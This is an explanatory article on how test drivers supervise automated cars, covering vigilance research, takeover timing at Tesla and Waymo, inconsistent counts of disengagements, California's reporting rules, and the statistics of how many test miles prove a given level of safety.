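Watching silent clips on a computer is very different from sitting in a moving car, so the exact miss rates do not apply to test drivers. The experiments may also understate the problem. When 4% of clips contain a hazard, one appears about every 25 clips, with only a few seconds between clips. If driving software fails once in 5,000 miles, a test driver averaging 25 mph goes about 200 hours between failures.

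### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Drivers can also watch the road, see an obstacle and still not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found this in experiments on a Swedish test track (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat was actually standing in for the automation. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing either a stationary car made of balloon material or a garbage bag, and the participant's car did not brake or give a warning.

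Twenty-one of the 76 participants who faced this test hit the obstacle, although they were looking at it. The researchers had told everyone that the system could miss objects in the lane and that the driver had to step in. They also gave reminders to anyone who looked away too often or for too long. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to find when each person reacted. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the participant's car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead car, and was fully visible again at about 2.5 seconds. Half of the participants had shown surprise by about 7.5 seconds before their car would reach it. Most therefore knew that something was there well before they had to act. Of the 21 who crashed,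 none braked and only about half steered.

The difference lay mainly in what they expected the car to do. Of the 46 drivers who said they had strongly trusted the automation to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. The high-trust group began steering a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust group. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so a crash may have influenced their answers, but the timings come from video.

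Holding the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). Holding the wheel may help more when the car swerves suddenly. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding it might counter-steer by reflex. An FSD user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* similarly said that if the car jerked the wheel while he or she was holding it, the resistance would switch the system off automatically. That could save time when the driver has only 0.7 seconds to correct a swerve. It would not help when the car carries on towards an obstacle, because there is no jerk to resist.

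The participants were members of the public on an empty track, and professionals may be more suspicious. But the participants had explicit instructions and had supervised the car for only half an hour, while a test driver may spend months with software that handles nearly everything well. Mangiamele's warning about FSD's apparent infallibility describes the same risk. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers also made their first response later, and came closer to a collision, when supervising than when driving themselves.

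### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied these findings to road testing. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say that a company should show three things before it relies on a test driver: that the driver is alert enough to respond in time, that the driver responds correctly, and that the failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

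The third requirement produces an odd result. When software fails every few miles, the driver expects trouble and stays ready. As failures become less frequent, the driver's attention drops, and a larger share of the failures gets through. The danger on the road depends on both numbers:

unstopped failures per mile = failures per mile × share of failures missed

The rates in the table are invented.

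| Miles between failures | Share missed by the driver | Miles between unstopped failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | All | 1,000,000 |

The second system fails 500 times less often than the first, but its driver misses failures 1,000 times more often, so the public is exposed to twice as many unstopped failures per mile. To match the first system's rate, the second driver could miss no more than one failure in 20. The third system fails so rarely that testing it would be safer than testing either of the others, even if the driver slept throughout. Testing is most dangerous between these extremes, when the software fails often enough to hurt people but too rarely to keep the driver alert. Koopman and Osyk therefore think companies should supervise more strictly as their software improves, even though managers who see fewer failures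 might be tempted to relax.

Koopman and Osyk also drew their curves from hypothetical data, and nobody has published a measured curve for professional test drivers. The evidence for a decline comes mostly from the laboratory. But Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times at Google and Mercedes-Benz rose as each company accumulated miles, and they attributed the rise to growing trust. The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so accumulated miles accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times.

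Test drivers do wait a long time between takeovers, though. In 2019, Waymo reported 110 takeovers in 1.45 million miles of testing in California, or one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. At 25 mph, that is about 66 eight-hour shifts between reported takeovers. The drivers probably intervened more often, since companies do not have to report every takeover, and the smaller corrections would have given them some practice.

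Better software may also leave a higher proportion of failures that are hard for the driver to catch. Suppose that out of 100 failures, 95 develop slowly and the driver misses 1% of those, while five are over in a second or two and the driver misses half. The driver misses about 3.5 of the 100, and roughly 70% of the missed failures are brief. If engineers fix most of the slow failures first, the driver will miss a larger share of those that remain, even if they are as attentive as before.

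Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, accepts part of this argument. He suggests in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that there may be a "valley of danger" between ordinary cruise control, which needs constant correction, and excellent automation. But he points out that software tends to struggle in complicated traffic, where drivers concentrate harder. If so, multiplying the two average rates would overstate the risk at busy junctions and could understate it on empty roads, where drivers are most likely to daydream.

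### Ways to keep the driver effective

Google pioneered two-person crews, according to Templeton. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road, while the other mainly monitors the software and glances up often. The second person can keep watch while the driver shifts position or looks away for a moment. Having a colleague in the car also makes the job less dull, and Templeton doubts that a driver would drift off completely with someone else there; the operator in the Tempe crash was alone.

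A second person helps more if the two tend to miss different failures. If each misses one failure in 10, independently of the other, both miss only one in 100. But if half of each person's misses are failures that fool everybody, such as when a car seems sure to brake and then doesn't, the pair would still miss about one in 20. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives some reason to doubt that a second person helps. In the laboratory, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in images, and having two people search together did not raise the detection rate.

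A spoken warning from the second person also takes time, and the driver then needs most of a second to respond, judging by the California figures. That is too slow for a sudden swerve towards a neighbouring car. Two-person crews are more promising for guarding against boredom and long glances away than for catching the fastest errors.

Limits on shift length protect against tiredness, but vigilance starts to decline long before a normal shift ends. Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour, and the simulator drivers within 40 minutes. Six-hour shifts with a single long break would prevent little of that decline. Short turns at the wheel should work better, and a two-person crew can swap places without returning to the depot.

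Cameras that track the driver's gaze can stop the most blatant lapses. The Tempe operator looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles, according to a police count cited by Stanton (2020), and even a crude monitor would have raised an alarm. But this method has limits, because the drivers who crashed in the Swedish experiments were looking at the obstacle. Gaze records may still give an early warning, since 70% of those drivers had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the half-hour before the crash. A company could use such records to decide who needs a break or more training.

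Waymo combines several of these measures in a fatigue programme that it has urged other companies to adopt. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* lists monitoring cameras, frequent breaks and training in recognising fatigue. Drivers also assess their own alertness before, during and after a shift. During long quiet periods, they get small tasks, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, to check whether their reactions are slowing. Axios gives no figures for how much the programme improves takeovers. A driver can be alert enough to press a button promptly and still trust the software too much.

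Additional warning systems could help test drivers recognise a problem. Templeton proposes an audible signal whenever the software decides to ignore something its sensors have detected. But drivers learn how far to trust a warning. In two experiments described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every trial contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half of them did. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much doubt slows a response.

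Planted test events can measure the share of failures that drivers miss, which is the main unknown. An engineer can make a car drift out of its lane or fail to brake for a dummy, without telling the driver when it will happen, and record whether the driver responds in time. The Swedish experiments are a model for such tests. These tests belong on a closed track or in a simulator, because a planted failure on a public road would endanger other people if the driver missed it.

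They may improve attention too. Of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, the only one that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. People then detected more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. False alarms matter a good deal in baggage screening and much less in a test car, where an unnecessary takeover usually just interrupts the run, although a needless swerve or hard stop can still cause a crash.

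Measuring a low miss rate takes many planted events. A driver who misses one failure in 100 has a 60% chance of getting through 50 events without a miss. A company therefore needs to pool results across its drivers. With 100 drivers and 50 events each, it could expect about 50 misses and could see which kinds of failure the drivers missed. Drivers who know they are on a test track will probably be more alert than usual, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low.

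### How well test drivers have done

Companies can reply that trained and monitored drivers have kept crashes rare, whatever happens in the laboratory. California's records offer some support. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports 159,840 takeovers and 124 crashes in the state's testing programme, or about one crash for every 1,300 takeovers. This ratio doesn't measure how often drivers fail to prevent a crash, because most takeovers involved no imminent collision, and in many crashes another driver hit the test car.

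Google's early data come closer to showing what a test driver can notice and stop. Dixit and colleagues report that the company's test drivers had formal training, including exercises in simulated rain, and could take over whenever they felt it necessary. From September 2014 to November 2015, they supervised 424,331 miles of automated driving. Google simulated 69 of their takeovers as if the driver had not intervened and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision. Its cars were in nine crashes over the same period, none of them the test car's fault.

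On those figures, the drivers stopped 13 out of 13 failures that would have caused a crash. That record is too short to rule out a high miss rate. Drivers who missed one dangerous failure in 10 would still have about a 25% chance of stopping 13 in a row (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). In February 2016, shortly after the period ended, a Google car with a test driver aboard caused a minor crash after its software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way.

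The drivers would have needed to stop about 29 such failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. At Google's rate of one would-be collision per 33,000 miles, that would take roughly 950,000 miles. If the software became ten times safer, it would take 9.5 million miles, and the drivers might be less attentive by then. A company can avoid this wait by staging 29 failures on a track in a few days.

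## Deciding when the driver takes over and counting the takeovers

A test driver who thinks the software may be making a mistake has to decide how long to wait before taking over. Waiting shows more of what the software does, including whether it corrects itself, but it puts people in and around the car at greater risk because the driver has less room to prevent a crash. A company's rule for when to take over also affects how many takeovers it records, and journalists, campaigners and regulators have all used those counts to judge driving systems.

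### How long to wait

In the earlier example, a car approaching a stationary queue at 65 mph had to begin ordinary braking about 120 metres away, or hard braking about 60 metres away. If the driver takes over at 120 metres, they can't find out whether the software would have braked at 110. Waiting until 70 metres would show them that the software was dangerously late, but leave them only 10 metres, or a third of a second, to press the pedal.

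Early takeovers carry some risk too. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Waymo prototype was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype rear-ended it.

In its 2024 tests of FSD, AMCI required its drivers to take control whenever the system's actions put the occupants, other motorists or the public at risk (AMCI Testing, 2024). A driver who follows that rule will often take over well before a collision is close.

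Drivers on a Tesla test team called Project Rodeo described a much later takeover point to Business Insider in 2024. The project's "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises the interviews with nine current and former Rodeo drivers and three engineers who had worked on Tesla's Autopilot software. Most of them asked to stay anonymous.

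John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking. Another driver said his car came within three feet of a cyclist before he stopped it, and that his trainer called the late reaction "perfect". Drivers also said supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, even when a situation had become uncomfortable.

Tesla's engineers wanted late takeovers because, one former engineer said, they needed to know what had led the car to its decision, and drivers who kept intervening early cut the recording off before that moment. The argument has some force, because if the car was about to brake for a red light half a second later, an engineer who treats the takeover as a failure may spend weeks fixing something that already works. None of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving FSD, but a dozen interviews can't show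 that the practice was safe, and the cyclist had not agreed to take part.

A late takeover rule also turns slow errors into split-second ones. When a car fails to slow down for a stop line, an attentive driver has several seconds to react, but a driver who deliberately waits until the last moment uses up most of that time. When an error is sudden, such as a swerve that leaves 0.7 seconds to correct, the driver has no time to wait. Late takeovers therefore add information mainly about errors that an early takeover would have stopped with time to spare.

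### AMCI's tests in 2024 and 2026

In its first test, AMCI Testing drove a 2024 Tesla Model 3 on city streets, rural two-lane highways, mountain roads and freeways. It reported more than 75 interventions in more than 1,000 miles, or about one every 13 miles. The errors included crossing the double yellow lines on a twisting mountain road and stopping at a green light, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time*.

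AMCI also found that an update made one fault worse. With version 12.5.1, FSD began to leave the left lane of a freeway only 0.2 miles before its exit. With version 12.5.3, it waited until 0.1 miles before the exit, which at 65 mph leaves about five and a half seconds to cross every lane. A driver can see this error coming, unlike a split-second failure, but it shows that testers can't assume results for one version apply to the next.

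Mangiamele, AMCI's director, suggested a target borrowed from the automatic landing systems of the 1970s, which had to fail less than once in 150,000 uses. FSD clearly fell far short of that, although the two rates are hard to compare because a landing is one well-defined manoeuvre, while a mile of road may contain six junctions or none.

In October 2024, AMCI tested version 12.5.4 in and around New York City and reported one intervention every 11 miles (AMCI Testing, 2024). New York's streets are probably harder than the average of the four road types in the earlier test, so the slightly worse rate doesn't show that the software had deteriorated.

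AMCI's list of the worst New York errors includes both sudden dangers and slower ones. FSD did not brake for a teenager who ran out from between parked cars, and it braked abruptly from 70 to 40 mph on a highway with nothing in its path. Either error could leave someone less than two seconds to react. FSD also accelerated to 37 mph in a 25 mph zone and turned right on red, which is illegal in New York, but a driver has more time to stop those errors. The rate of one per 11 miles counts them all equally, so it doesn't show how many split-second failures the drivers encountered.

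AMCI tested FSD again in July 2026, driving version 14.3.4 for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather. AMCI Testing (2026) found that the system had "dramatically improved", with strong lane positioning and vehicle control. It still had occasional glitches and made several navigation errors that AMCI called unacceptable, particularly for a robotaxi. AMCI thought the main danger was now the driver, who sees the car do well and comes to expect that it always will.

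The press release gives no intervention count, so we can't tell from it how much the rate had improved since 2024. The navigation errors can't replace that count, because a wrong turn may inconvenience the passengers without endangering anyone. AMCI planned to test rain and fog next, so the 2026 results don't cover the poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating.

### Three rates for one generation of software

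Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* compares AMCI's first result with crowdsourced figures from Tesla owners who used the 12.5.1 versions of FSD. Together they give three very different rates for closely related software.

| Miles per event | What counted as an event | Who drove |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | FSD put someone at risk and the driver took control | AMCI Testing's professional drivers, more than 1,000 miles |
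| 31 | Any disengagement | Tesla owners, more than 14,000 miles |
| 174 | A critical disengagement | The same owners over the same miles |

Most crowdsourced figures for FSD come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that compiles owners' records of their drives. Under its rules, a disengagement occurs when the owner has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct the car. A disengagement is critical if it concerns safety, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light, and non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane, merged badly or drove discourteously. The site uses "intervention" for something milder, such as a light tap on the accelerator that leaves FSD on, while AMCI uses it for a takeover that forces the system off.

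The gap between 31 and 174 miles comes entirely from the definition, since the owners and the drives were the same. Over 14,000 miles, those rates imply about 450 disengagements, of which about 80 were critical. Counting only the critical ones made the same driving look more than five times better.

The gap between 174 and 13 miles is harder to explain, because AMCI's rule and the tracker's definition of "critical" sound alike. One figure is based on about 75 events and the other on about 80, so chance can't explain a difference that large. AMCI's drivers may have had a stricter idea of risk. They would take over from a car doing 37 mph in a 25 mph zone, whereas an owner might accept that speed or log the takeover as non-critical.

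The type of road also has a large effect. Suppose a system needs a critical takeover once every 20 miles in the city and once every 1,000 miles on the motorway. An owner who does a fifth of their driving in the city will record one every 93 miles, while a tester who does four-fifths of it there will record one every 25. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker's figure for city driving was 40 miles per critical intervention, up from 21. Both figures are much closer to AMCI's 13 miles.

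Owners can also avoid trouble in ways that go unrecorded. Someone who knows that FSD mishandles a certain junction may switch it off one street earlier or take another route, whereas a tester looking for faults has good reason to leave it on.

Even the version number can be misleading. According to Fortune, Tesla moved highway driving to its end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, months after city driving. The 12.5 releases therefore include two quite different highway systems, and an average over all of them doesn't accurately describe either system.

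AMCI asked regulators to define which system actions warrant an intervention and how to score each one. A common definition would remove the confusion over what counts as an intervention, though testers would still need to report rates separately by type of road. Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without these details. For example, the 25-fold improvement in critical interventions that Tesla announced for version 15 depends on which takeovers Tesla calls critical and where the cars were driving.

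### What owners' records show about newer versions

Electrek noted during the rollout of version 14 that Tesla did not publish takeover data. Electrek called the crowdsourced figures "far from perfect" but the best available. Elias Martinez, who runs the tracker, isn't promoting Tesla. He told Fortune (2025) in July that the company should not have launched even ten robotaxis.

For *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's underlying data in June 2026. Owners had recorded one critical disengagement per 128 miles on version 10.12.2, one per 395 miles on version 13.2.9 and one per roughly 1,950 miles on version 14 as a whole. The improvement from version 13 to version 14 is about fivefold, which is consistent with AMCI's impression of a much better system.

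The tracker had shown a far higher figure for version 14.1, about 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement. When the figure fell sharply with version 14.2, some people concluded that the software had become much worse. Roth found that the peak came from a handful of drives by owners with early access. If a small group logs 9,000 miles and one critical disengagement, a second one halves the figure to 4,500, even if the software hasn't changed.

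Roth also checked whether inexperienced owners had lowered the figure, since Tesla gave a free trial of version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars. Leaving out owners with fewer than 50 logged miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by no more than half a percentage point. Among 17 owners with usable figures for both versions 13 and 14, that share rose slightly. Roth did find a real setback in version 14.3.2, which caused more disengagements overall, although critical ones did not become noticeably more frequent.

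The comparison of 17 owners is weak evidence because it included only owners who had a critical disengagement on both versions, which leaves out those who had stopped having them. Of the owners' records for version 14, 76% contained no critical disengagement. As the software improves, the tracker's main figure depends on fewer events, so it becomes less reliable just as people want to use it for finer comparisons.

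The owners are also a selected group. Roth found data from 387 of them, a tiny fraction of FSD's subscribers, and most were experienced and motivated users in North America. They may notice more errors than an ordinary owner, but they may also be more willing to let FSD finish a maneuver, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger.

Since version 14.3.3, FSD has also shown drivers how many miles the car has gone since their last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver proud of a 900-mile streak may hesitate to brake. If drivers do hesitate, the takeover rate will fall without any change in the software, and some drivers will respond later to real errors.

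Long streaks without an intervention are weak evidence of reliability. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that an owner, David Moss, crossed the United States without one, driving more than 2,700 miles. If critical disengagements occurred at random, on average once every 1,950 miles, about one in four trips of that length would have none (e^(−2,700/1,950) ≈ 0.25). Moss avoided minor takeovers too, which is a stricter standard, but he probably drove mostly on highways, and Tesla publicised his trip because it went well.

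Roth compared the tracker's figure with Tesla's own crash statistics, which give one major crash per 5.3 million supervised miles. The comparison yields about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. Perhaps very few of those moments would have ended in a major crash, or perhaps the owners were good at preventing the crashes. A count of takeovers can't settle this, because it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

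### Replaying the drive without the takeover

Counterfactual replay is a simulation of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. It gives engineers a way to let drivers take over early and still learn something about the error. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo replayed the takeovers from 6.1 million miles of driving with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. The method had four steps:

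1. Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. They then simulated the path that the software would have driven over the next few seconds.
2. They compared this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the car never overlapped with another road user, they recorded no contact.
3. If it did overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted. After a response time, the modelled person braked or swerved as hard as a human could.
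4. They compared the paths again. If the two still touched, the engineers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car had hit.

The third step is necessary because recorded traffic can't react to a simulated car. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again. Without the third step, the replay would show the car behind hitting the simulated car as it slowed.

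For the replays, Waymo used the software version that had been in the car at the time. Its engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so a replay with newer software would have tested it on the same events used to improve it.

The replay produced no contact in more than 99.9% of the takeovers. It predicted 27 contacts that the drivers had avoided, or about one every 226,000 miles. In four of them, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right, and in the simulation the software turned into it. Waymo also recorded 20 actual contacts, two of which would have been worse without the takeover, according to the replay. Of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag, five reached that severity only in simulation, so a count of actual crashes would have missed them.

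These figures also show how much the definition of a takeover can change the count within one company. If 27 contacts made up less than 0.1% of the takeovers, Waymo's drivers must have taken over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles. In California, Waymo reported about one takeover every 13,200 miles for the same year. The roads were different, but the definition probably explains most of the gap. The Phoenix figure includes every time the system was switched off, whereas California asked only for takeovers related to safety or a fault.

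The weak point of replay is the model of how other people would have reacted. In a hypothetical replay, two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart, when the software in the front car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². If the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.0 second, the rear car stops 1.6 metres short of the front car. If that driver takes 1.3 seconds, the rear car hits the front car at about 12 mph. Both response times are quite normal, so an engineer can turn a near miss into a collision by changing the assumed response time by 0.3 seconds.

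Waymo's published results used a single predicted response for each situation. The alternative is to simulate a range of responses and report a probability, such as a 30% chance of contact. Schwall and colleagues mention this approach but chose a single response for clarity. Waymo also built and owned the models, so outsiders could not rerun the cases with slower or more distracted drivers.

One of the most serious simulated collisions depended on an assumption about how another driver would have behaved. Late at night, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not have swerved. This was cautious because it counted against Waymo, but a different assumption could have removed the collision from the results.

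The uncertainty grows with the length of the replay, because every extra second gives the other road users more choices. The recorded sensor data also become less suitable as the simulated car moves away from the path the real car took. Some information is therefore still lost when the driver takes over early. A sudden swerve needs only a second or two of replay, so the method suits split-second failures well, as long as the driver noticed the error and took over.

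### California's takeover reports

From 2014, California required companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode after the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Each company had to decide for itself what safe operation required. If a driver braked because the car seemed a little close to a cyclist, one company could count the takeover and another could call it a precaution and leave it out.

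The early reports were hard to compare for other reasons too. Banerjee and colleagues examined 5,328 disengagements from 12 manufacturers and found that each company used its own format. Bosch and GM Cruise labelled all of theirs as planned tests. In the first set of reports, Mercedes-Benz, with two cars on the road, had one disengagement every 1.7 miles, while Google, with 49 cars, had one every 1,244 miles. Google's software was probably much better, but the ratio of more than 700 to 1 also reflects how the companies counted and where they drove.

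A public ranking would also have rewarded the wrong behaviour. A company could improve its figure by driving on easier roads or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. A company that tested in difficult traffic with cautious drivers would rank lower, even though it would learn more.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against such rankings in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which accompanied reports on more than 9 million test miles. It said the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and miles driven under permits for commercial service. They also exclude any system below SAE Level 3, so FSD's supervised miles never appeared in them. According to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), Tesla has logged 562 test miles with the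 state since 2016 and none since 2019.

People still used the figures to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Comparing a company with its own past is fairer than comparing it with a rival, since its rules for takeovers are more likely to have stayed the same. But moving its cars to harder streets could also have caused Nuro's drop.

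California adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, and dropped the disengagement reports. The state's DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies no longer have to report test drivers' routine or precautionary takeovers, only those that respond to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

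California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text of the regulations, requires companies to report these failures every month, with the time, the location and a description of the cause that a non-technical person can understand. Companies must include every such failure, even if counterfactual replay predicts that it would have been harmless without the takeover. The requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect, which means late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of their adoption.

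California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other data that companies must now supply, including hard braking, cars that get stuck and miles driven. Under the January text, a hard-braking event occurs when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. For each event, the company must state what kind of object the system was braking for, and the options include "no recognized object", which should help the department find cars that brake when nothing is in the way.

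The new failure reports still depend on the company's judgement. For example, software might pull out into a gap half a second too short because it slightly overestimated the distance. Every component may have worked as its engineers intended, so the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the test driver took over only as a precaution. The department could reply that the system had not driven reliably.

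The hard-braking rule is less open to interpretation because it uses measured speeds, but it covers only braking by the automated system. If the software fails to brake for a pedestrian and the test driver stops the car, the state will learn of it only if the company classifies the error as a system failure.

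## Calculating what a number of miles proves

After deciding what counts as a failure, a tester still has to use the number of failures to estimate how often the car will fail in future driving. A car that drives 1,000 miles without a dangerous failure may be extremely reliable, or it may fail once every 2,000 miles on average. A car with that failure rate would complete 1,000 miles without a failure about six times in ten.

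### The Poisson model

That estimate comes from the Poisson model, which gives the probability of seeing a certain number of events when they occur at random at a steady average rate. If the failure rate is λ per mile and the test covers n miles, the expected number of failures is λn. The probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

If a car fails once every 2,000 miles and the test covers 1,000 miles, λn is 0.5. The model gives a 61% chance of no failures, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more.

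Testers who use this formula have to assume that every mile carries the same risk, that a failure in one mile doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, and that someone notices every failure. None of these assumptions is quite true on the road, and the errors usually make the evidence weaker than the formula suggests.

The model also shows how far a count may be off by chance. For counts above about 30, the 95% interval is roughly the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) gives 75 interventions in 1,000 miles. The square root of 75 is 8.7, so the interval runs from 58 to 92 interventions, or one every 11 to 17 miles.

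If a much better system had needed only three interventions over the same distance, an exact calculation would put the rate between one every 114 miles and one every 1,600 miles. The same test therefore measures the rate much less precisely as the software improves.

### The zero-failure bound

When a test produces no failures, the formula shrinks to P(0) = e^(−λn). The tester can then look for the highest failure rate at which a clean test would still have a 5% chance:

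e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n per mile. After 1,000 clean miles, that bound is one failure every 333 miles. To show that a split-second failure is rarer than one in 100,000 miles, a tester needs 300,000 clean miles, or 300 tests as long as AMCI's. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 miles in total.

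The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

AMCI proposes holding cars to the automatic-landing standard of less than one failure in 150,000 uses. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets this goal, a tester would need about 450,000 trials without a failure. How hard that is depends on what counts as a trial. If the software updates its plan 20 times a second and a company counts every update, it can collect 450,000 trials in a little over six hours.

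Counting those updates as separate trials would add almost no evidence, because a car that plans correctly at one moment will usually do so again a twentieth of a second later. Salako and Muhammad (2026) also count individual software decisions as trials in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, but they concede that independence is "only approximate, at best". Complete encounters, such as one left turn across traffic, are a more sensible unit to count.

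### The RAND analysis

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to crashes, injuries and deaths. They used human drivers' 2013 rates as the benchmark and calculated the miles needed to answer three questions with 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
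|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the zero-failure bound, dividing three by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

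Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more miles because the test has to include deaths. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so an estimate with 95% confidence needs (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths occur in about 8.8 billion miles.

Proving a 20% improvement requires distinguishing two similar death counts. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer about 43. But the safer fleet could easily have 48 deaths by chance, which is too close to 54 to prove that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a fleet would have only a 50% chance of proving its improvement in 5 billion miles. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, the figure in the table, or 215 billion if the improvement is only 5%.

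Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that the human benchmark is uncertain. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches one year's drivers may be less safe than a later year's drivers. Many human crashes also go unreported. The researchers concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation.

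### Fleets that have since driven that far

Waymo has now passed 275 million miles, the shortest of the three distances for deaths. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they add about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, they reached 275 million in early July.

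However, the 275-million-mile test allows no deaths, and a Waymo car has been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

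Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. A fair test would also need a different benchmark from RAND's, which covers all American roads, because Waymo's published comparisons cover city streets. The human and Waymo figures must also use the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed car per 100. Waymo counts crashed cars, so comparing its figure with a count of human crashes would make its cars look about twice as bad as they are.

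Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare it with human drivers on less extreme outcomes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the gap.

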